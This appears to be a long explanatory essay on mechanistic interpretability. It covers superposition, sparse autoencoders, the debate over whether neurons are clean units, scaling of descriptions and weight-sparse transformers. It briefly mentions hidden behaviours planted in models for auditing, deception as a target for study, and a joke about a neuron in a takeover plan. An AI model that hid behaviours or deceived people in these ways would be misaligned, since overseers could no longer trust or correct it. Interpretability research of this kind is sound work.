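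*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with networks small enough to design by hand. Their input is a point with coordinates *x* and *y*. In the "monosemantic" network, the four first-layer neurons detect *x* > 0, *x* < 0, *y* > 0 and *y* < 0, while the "polysemantic" one has neurons that mix the coordinates. But turning the input axes by 45 degrees would swap the two labels without changing either network. Suppose we described each point by *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y* instead. Since *x* = (*u* + *v*) ÷ 2, the neuron for *x* > 0 now detects *u* + *v* > 0, which mixes the new coordinates, while a neuron for *x* + *y* > 0 detects *u* > 0, which depends on only one of them.

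The choice of axes still matters, because a network applies its non-linear rule to each neuron separately. If two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1 and 0. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates 0 and about −1.41, and the rule gives 0 and 0. Training may therefore favor features that line up with neurons, though *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* stresses that this does not eliminate polysemantic neurons.

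*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, though people often treat them as the same thing. Polysemanticity is an observation, which neuroscientists were already discussing for brain cells in the 1960s. Superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, namely that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Badly chosen axes could produce polysemantic neurons without any superposition.

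A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a network has only two activations, which can be negative, and stores three features in them by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. When only A is present, A reads as 1. The totals for B and C are both −0.5, so both read as zero, and there is no error. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.50 and 0.87, and A and B each read as only 0.5.

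If each of the three features is present independently in 1 per cent of inputs, at least one is present in about 3 per cent and two or more in about 0.03 per cent, so they interfere in about 1 per cent of the inputs where any of them occurs. A network may do better by tolerating these rare errors than by giving up a feature. But a researcher who examined only the first activation would find that it depends on three unrelated features. On this account, features share a neuron because they seldom occur together, not because they have anything in common, so the neuron has no meaning of its own.

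### Sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries

If features overlap in this way, researchers have to separate them before they can describe them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816, so the list of possible features quickly becomes too long to search by hand.

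A sparse autoencoder automates the search by learning a dictionary of features, each with its own direction and strength. In a common design, training minimises

error in rebuilding the activations + λ × (sum of the features' strengths),

where λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features at once. The method had some early success. In the early layers of InceptionV1, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports, it split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

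The dictionaries are not very stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, about 30 per cent of the features appeared again from a different start. The features that did not reappear could still be real, but if they are, each dictionary is missing some of the features the model uses.

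*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reports evidence that making a dictionary larger does not produce a complete set of basic parts. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed, but they also split existing features into narrower ones. Features could also be broken down into other features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

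The penalty in the training formula can lead an autoencoder to combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder that uses both features is penalised for a total strength of 2. A single feature for "red triangle", pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, which makes the penalty about 30 per cent lower. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the network would need 40 directions, but a large dictionary could list 400 combinations. Someone who counted the dictionary's entries would overestimate the network's complexity, because the autoencoder created the combinations.

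Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The usual summary scores, such as how well automatically written explanations fit the features, barely differed between these transformers and trained ones. Some features of the trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the scores were a poor way to find them. The scores may be similar because text already contains overlapping features, which random weights largely preserve. A high score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence about what training produced. Accurate probes need to be compared with probes on untrained networks for the same reason.

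The features have also disappointed in use. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford University's website, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but could also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin claims that these methods consistently fail to remove polysemanticity even when they rebuild the activations accurately. That is a broad claim from one independent researcher who proposes an alternative, but the narrower complaints are hard to dismiss.

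Part of the difficulty may come from expecting each unit to match one human concept. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that more stable units tend to have a more consistent meaning. In the language model Gemma2-2B, however, such a unit rarely corresponded to a single sememe, a basic unit of meaning in human language, while combinations of several units often did. A person might therefore have to interpret units in combination, which is more work than interpreting them one at a time but still possible.

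### A curve instead of a list

Some quantities don't suit a list of features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and predict a line break if the next word won't fit. If lines are 80 characters wide and the current one has 74, "description" has to go on the next line.

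A dictionary represented the character count as a family of overlapping features, each active over its own range of counts. But the activations for successive counts lay along one smooth curve, which twists through a small number of dimensions, so the features were more like marked positions on this curve than separate concepts. Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating the curve for one relative to the curve for the other, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full.

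If a dictionary has ten features for the count and ten for the width (the numbers are invented), describing the comparison with those features may require an entry for each of the 100 pairs. Describing it with curves requires only the two shapes and one rotation. This description is much shorter, and it also explains why the 100 entries form a pattern.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues turned to another kind of unit, a workspace of verbalizable representations, which are ones a model can put into words. These representations come with a natural label, but a description limited to them would leave out anything else that affects the model's output.

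### The case for returning to neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and led the study of curve detectors, and he now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He argues that he and others misread the evidence that turned the field away from neurons, and that researchers can study networks without first training a second network to untangle them.

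His best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata says he had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might show. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the nose of a bullet train also activates it, and round shapes inhibit it.

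These extra cases contradict an earlier reason for calling the neuron polysemantic. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether such a neuron might detect something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, in which case other sleek things should activate it too. The explainer says researchers had run experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron. Its responses to foxes, pool tables and trains suggest that those experiments missed something.

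But the V shape may not fully explain the neuron's responses. HeadTopics reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. "It detects V shapes" and "it detects cats and cars, which share a V shape" predict different responses to a plain drawn V, so a test with drawn shapes, like the one on the curve detectors, would show how much the V alone explains.

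Cammarata also reconsiders the one circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature in one layer seems to spread across several dog neurons in the next. The researchers assumed that later neurons would read the car feature back out of this combination, as the neurons in the example with three features do. Cammarata now says that nothing does, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. If he is right, there was much less direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 than many people supposed. This doesn't rule out superposition in other networks, and Barez and colleagues still listed it as a cause of polysemantic neurons in November 2026.

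Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had an obvious meaning. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He trained versions with improvements that other researchers had later introduced to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. The number of neurons and the training data stayed the same, so if a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, this change should not have removed it.

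Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but he reports that their neurons represented broader categories instead. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a large network had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is probably his best evidence, because the two explanations make different predictions and he varied the size directly. However, the networks he tested only classify images, and other researchers would have to repeat the judgements about what counts as interpretable.

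### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and gradually adds others related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined two unrelated patterns.

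Cammarata therefore recommends looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run next. A neuron that enables a later calculation might do so in several situations with no obvious subject in common.

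Other puzzling neurons turned out to have a simpler explanation. Thezvi quotes an example of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata had missed the connection to the addresses because he didn't know what they said. When he decoded them, he found words with "pr" in them.

Recursive generalization explains the grouping but does not always provide a short description of it. "Iy" and "do it yourself" have no property in common, so describing that neuron requires either listing its meanings or tracing the history that connects them. A long enough chain of small steps could connect almost anything. Cammarata believes most neurons stop after one or two steps, which would keep the lists short. Any neuron that continued much further would be awkward to describe even though it grew in an orderly way.

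His main numbers for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as inneratom-ai explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Older networks that replace negative totals with zero have only the positive pole. In many newer language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can have either sign. A negative product pushes the model's output in the opposite direction from a positive one.

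If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, the share of neurons in which both poles do may be lower. It would be 81 per cent if the two poles were independent. Even in those neurons, the positive and negative poles might have quite different jobs.

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, his project at OpenAI classed only about 1.7 per cent of them as interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 per cent, based on a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, much smaller than the uncertainty over what counts as one main meaning.

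### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made this objection soon after the essay appeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

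People are good at finding something in common among any list of items. Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. A label found this way is only a guess until it predicts something new. An "Italian products" neuron should also respond to prosecco, but not to Swiss watches. The V shape has passed part of such a test, but we can't tell from an audit's percentage how many other labels would.

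Cammarata acknowledges that his 90 per cent figure depends on how far the audit goes into weak activations and on what the auditor counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. He regards these as related offshoots, but a stricter auditor could count several meanings. He is also somewhat against applying one standard to all neurons, and says the figure should be only a rough guide. That is a reasonable way to explore a network, but it makes the figure hard for anyone else to check.

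Thezvi complains that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. The main figures differ in the network, the unit and the standard:

| Audit | Network | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Small one-layer language model | Median neuron's score on a scale of 0 to 14 | 0 |
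| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Improved InceptionV1, last layer | Neurons that are easy to interpret | 99–100% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same network, so larger models with cleaner neurons can't explain the difference. But the 2023 project scored each automatically written explanation of a neuron by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main meaning could fail that test if its explanation was poor, or if the explanation predicted when the neuron would activate but not how strongly. The new figure suggests that 1.7 per cent greatly understated how many neurons have a meaning people could recognise, but it doesn't follow that people can now predict the activations of 70 per cent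 of them.

Other critics doubt that labels for neurons add up to an understanding of the network. Nanda worries, in Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have the complete picture. His deliberately silly example is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts, whose defence of interpretability research appeared earlier, called the essay little more than a hunch. It also says that Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models.

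Hilton's number and Cammarata's could both be about right, because they measure different things. Someone can know the main job of each part in a machine without knowing how the parts work together. Cammarata replies in part that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each answer constrains the others. He concludes from this that studying neurons and their connections might provide most of what people need, but he calls that conclusion highly speculative.

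Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 and develops ways to use what happens inside models. In November it announced a training method that rewards a model partly on signals from its internal activations. As Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the company has tested this only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems and is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly. Goodfire's interest makes tests by other groups more valuable, though it doesn't show that Cammarata is wrong.

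### Testing neurons as units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which predates the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons in MLP layers with features from sparse autoencoders and found that the neurons were just as sparse. They then built a method to trace circuits through the neurons. A main reason to prefer sparse autoencoders was that they describe a model's activity with few active units, so this result removes much of their advantage. It doesn't show that a person can understand the neurons.

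Goodfire published its promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons, called experts, on each token. They identified three ways in which neurons could have failed as units of description. Single neurons might have no identifiable role, they might respond to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or descriptions might be too vague to predict their activations.

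The researchers first deleted weak activations. In each layer, the model's chosen experts have 4,096 neurons, and they kept only the 320 most active for each token. Setting the other 92.2 per cent to zero raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. So most of the model's ordinary performance depends on a small share of its neurons for any given token, and those are the neurons whose strong activations are easiest to describe.

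They then traced what activates each neuron and what its activation affects, and grouped these connections into modes, which are sets of cases where the neuron performs a similar function. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for "tornado". The paper states that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so its claim is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay.

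Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested them with a judge model. Given a description, the judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. If a neuron rarely activates, though, most of the passages the judge picks out could be false positives. Suppose the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions and a neuron activates on one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also about 5,000 that don't.

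In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token. They then deleted the neuron and inserted the simulated values, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results answer part of Nanda's complaint, because a label that only seemed to fit afterwards would probably not make either possible.

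These descriptions work best for strong activations. The neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and Tigges and colleagues found that the descriptions became less precise as activations weakened. The same was true of InceptionV1's curve detectors. A rise of 2.9 per cent in average loss might be harmless, or it might come largely from unusual inputs, and we can't tell which from the average alone. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that risks often arise in edge cases, the discarded activations deserve more attention than their average effect suggests.

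In an independent test from Anthropic's fellows programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its function in the output is simple, since in both cases it makes "John" more likely.

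A neuron always adds the same set of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation. If that set combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that neurons' outputs don't combine concepts arbitrarily, at least as far as the tool used to read those outputs can detect. It doesn't show whether the situations that activate a neuron can be described briefly.

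They also found that a neuron's contribution would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers, so researchers don't need a new vocabulary for each layer. Facts are less compact, since making a model get one wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could work out from them how the model recalls it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to change models' behaviour. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that the researchers had deliberately altered. Neurons seem to be useful units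 of description, but a trained classifier can still find information that the best individual neurons miss.

The Goodfire paper's sparsity results came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four model families that don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

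But the number of neurons needed still rose. By these figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many for each token. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One that he describes tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. People can understand that description without special training, but to explain a single prediction by the largest model, they would have to read about 20 times as many descriptions as for the smallest.

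## How long a faithful description gets as models grow

Explaining even a single prediction takes more neuron descriptions for a larger model than for a smaller one. An account of everything the model does would be far longer. Its length depends on how much error people accept, because the first entries usually remove much more error than the later ones. The quantization model is an attempt to calculate how quickly the error removed by each new entry shrinks.

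### A catalogue of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. The model rests on three assumptions:

1. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
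2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks get further down the list.
3. A few quanta help with many predictions and most help with very few. The *k*th most used quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*⁻⁽ᵅ⁺¹⁾, where α is a positive constant.

Adding up the shares of all the quanta after the *n*th gives the loss that remains when a network has learned only the first *n*:

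remaining loss = constant × *n*⁻ᵅ

This leaves aside the part of the loss that no network could remove. The same sum applies to a catalogue that describes *n* quanta and ignores the rest. To halve what it leaves unexplained, the catalogue has to become *m* times longer, where *m*⁻ᵅ = 1/2, so *m* = 2^(1/α). If α is 0.5, *m* is 4, and a catalogue of 1,000 entries has to grow to 4,000. If α is 0.1, *m* is 1,024, and the same catalogue needs about a million entries.

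Michaud and colleagues estimated α in two ways, using a family of open language models called Pythia. First, they measured how the loss fell as the models got larger. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend, and got an exponent of 0.083 from six models. With that exponent, halving the unexplained loss would take about 4,200 times as many entries.

Second, Michaud and colleagues looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how their loss depended on the weights. Many of the groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the first estimate implied. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two results compatible. But an exponent of 1.24 makes α equal to 0.24, and halving the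 unexplained loss would then take only 18 times as many entries. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether the catalogue would be long but feasible or impossible to compile.

The model also predicts that, if each quantum takes up the same number of weights, a network ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta, so a complete catalogue of them would be ten times as long. People who think the parts are untidy also expect a full description to grow as fast as the network. The difference would be that a person could understand the entries if the parts are quanta, but not if they are untidy.

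Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several different model sizes. Either several quanta contribute to each of those predictions, or learning is gradual. The quanta may also depend on one another, in which case a catalogue of them would have to include those dependencies.

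Later work adds to these doubts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of a network's size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from a different assumption, about the barriers a network has to overcome in training. A smooth power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a list of separate skills produces it.

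### What a short proof leaves out

For very small networks, researchers can directly measure the trade-off between a description's length and its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning descriptions of networks into mathematical proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the approach can test a description from any source. A program takes the description and the network's weights, and calculates a level of performance the network is certain to reach. That guaranteed level is higher when the description is more accurate, and simpler descriptions take less computation to check.

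Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. Each has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down and copies what it attends to. The table shows how much accuracy three kinds of proof could guarantee.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
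|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the network's architecture to check far fewer inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the description of what the head does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks' actual accuracy doesn't depend on the proof, so the guarantees fall only because each proof has to assume the worst possible behavior from the parts its description leaves out. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks that the description fitted more closely.

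Small errors cause the most trouble. Suppose a description ignores 100 parts of a network, each of which shifts the answer up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof that doesn't include a reason for the cancellation has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They speculate that there is often no short, humanly understandable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

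This is evidence that a network can be untidy even when it has recognisable features and circuits. The untidiness matters most to people who want guarantees, because a description of a network's typical behaviour can ignore noise that usually cancels out. These networks have one layer and no MLPs, and errors have many more places to build up in a larger network.

### What GPT-4 loses when a dictionary replaces its activations

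Nobody can run every possible input through a large language model, so researchers measure its average loss instead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of one layer of GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of those activations. The loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation.

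By the usual measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. That measure compares the damage from the autoencoder's reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Training computation is a better measure because it relates the error to differences between real models, and a tenfold difference in training is large.

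More features would reduce the error, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results that splits the reconstruction error into a part that shrinks as the dictionary grows and a part that doesn't. With 32 features per token, the first part falls roughly as *n*⁻⁰·¹⁶, where *n* is the number of features in the dictionary. Halving it would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion. The second part amounts to about 20 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers had not been sure it would exist, and suggest it could be noise or some structure that a list of features doesn't capture.

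*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, between 0.12 and 0.18, for lists of numbers that represent whole scientific abstracts. Halving the error there would take about 50 to 300 times as many features.

Among models with the same design as GPT-4, larger ones needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features helped them less. This makes it less likely that a description will grow much more slowly than the network. However, some of the extra length may come from the method, because larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones and use many entries for what a single curve could describe.

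A larger dictionary may also need longer descriptions of its features. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a common automatic test gave a high score to the explanation that it responds to "stop" in general, because the test gave too little weight to false alarms. Gao and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, since the features become more specific and a loose label fits them less well.

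### How many predictions researchers can trace

An accurate dictionary of features doesn't show how a model gets from one feature to the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers describe a way to follow these steps. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that approximates them with features people can label more easily. Then, for a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features influenced one another and the output.

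The Anthropic team used such graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify, and the examples they published are their successes. Even a good graph covers only one prompt and describes a substitute that only approximates the model. Someone with a thousand graphs would still have to work out what the separate explanations had in common.

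*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Goodfire and Imperial College London, starts from mechanisms that recur across prompts. The researchers recorded which neurons most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then tested groups of up to 128 neurons on ten million new prompts. To pass on a prompt, a group had to meet two main conditions. Deleting it had to change the prediction substantially, and the prediction had to survive when the researchers deleted the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that matter for a large share of prompts.

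One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Together, those layers contain 86,016 neurons. Deleting all six neurons changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, while deleting any one of them had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four of the widely used neurons changed the probability by 0.08.

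| Layers in which a group had to account for the neurons' contribution | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

Shilov and colleagues call these explanations partial. The tests left the attention heads untouched, and the model has 32 layers. Many of the groups handle common phrases or single tokens. Thousands of groups were needed to cover about a tenth of the prompts, as one would expect from a long inventory. The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

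Some entries in such an inventory cover several tasks. Shilov and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which 28 neurons in one layer of the same model perform addition, both in arithmetic problems and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Different sets of these neurons follow cycles of different lengths, much like the circles in networks trained on modular addition. Supporting the shared-structure view would take a great many more cases like this.

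### The price of building legibility in

Developers could train a model to have a short description instead of searching for one after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

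The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

The circuit that closes a quotation has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Earlier circuits made of autoencoder features could need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

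Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so a high average indicates a list within a list. If the model counts this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model write too few closing brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

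Gao and colleagues picked three simple-looking circuits to examine by hand, and each took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have hundreds of other connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would have been hard to find without knowing the task. In more complex tasks, concepts often remained spread over several nodes that also did other things.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. One weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so a weight that makes sense across them is better evidence that the model is orderly than a circuit that makes sense on one task.

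These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap, but don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. This strongly supports the premise that developers will drop constraints that keep a network legible, at least in the case of this one. Cheaper computation wouldn't change the choice much, because developers could spend the savings on dense models instead. Other changes may make a network easier to read without making it perform worse, such as the improvements to InceptionV1 that, according to Cammarata, also made its last layer easier to read.

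When the researchers made a sparse model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the model interpretable. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A sparse model might still help people understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with simple maps that translate activations between them. When they edited a sparse model's activations to represent the other type of quotation mark and translated the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output that mark. The method worked less well in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues suggest using it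 on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too many resources.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

Ordinary models might become more legible as they grow, even without any constraint, because a network with more neurons has less need to use one neuron for several jobs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

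More than 1,900 people took part. For each of 767 units, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. People scored about 80 per cent on every model, regardless of its size or the amount of training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest designs did slightly worse than the oldest model, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Scores also fell sharply when the researchers chose pairs of images with less extreme activations.

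This result and Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower neurons could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A neuron for one kind of sports car may be no easier to recognise from 18 pictures than a neuron for cars in general. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared models that differed in much besides size, while Cammarata varied the size of a single design. Their study is still the better evidence on whether strangers find the units of larger models easier to understand, because it used many people with no stake in the answer. All nine models are tiny by current standards, and none is a language model.

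The evidence from language models is more encouraging. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model does, as the shared-structure view predicts. But the larger model also has more to describe, so we can't tell from this proportion whether a full description grows more slowly than the model.

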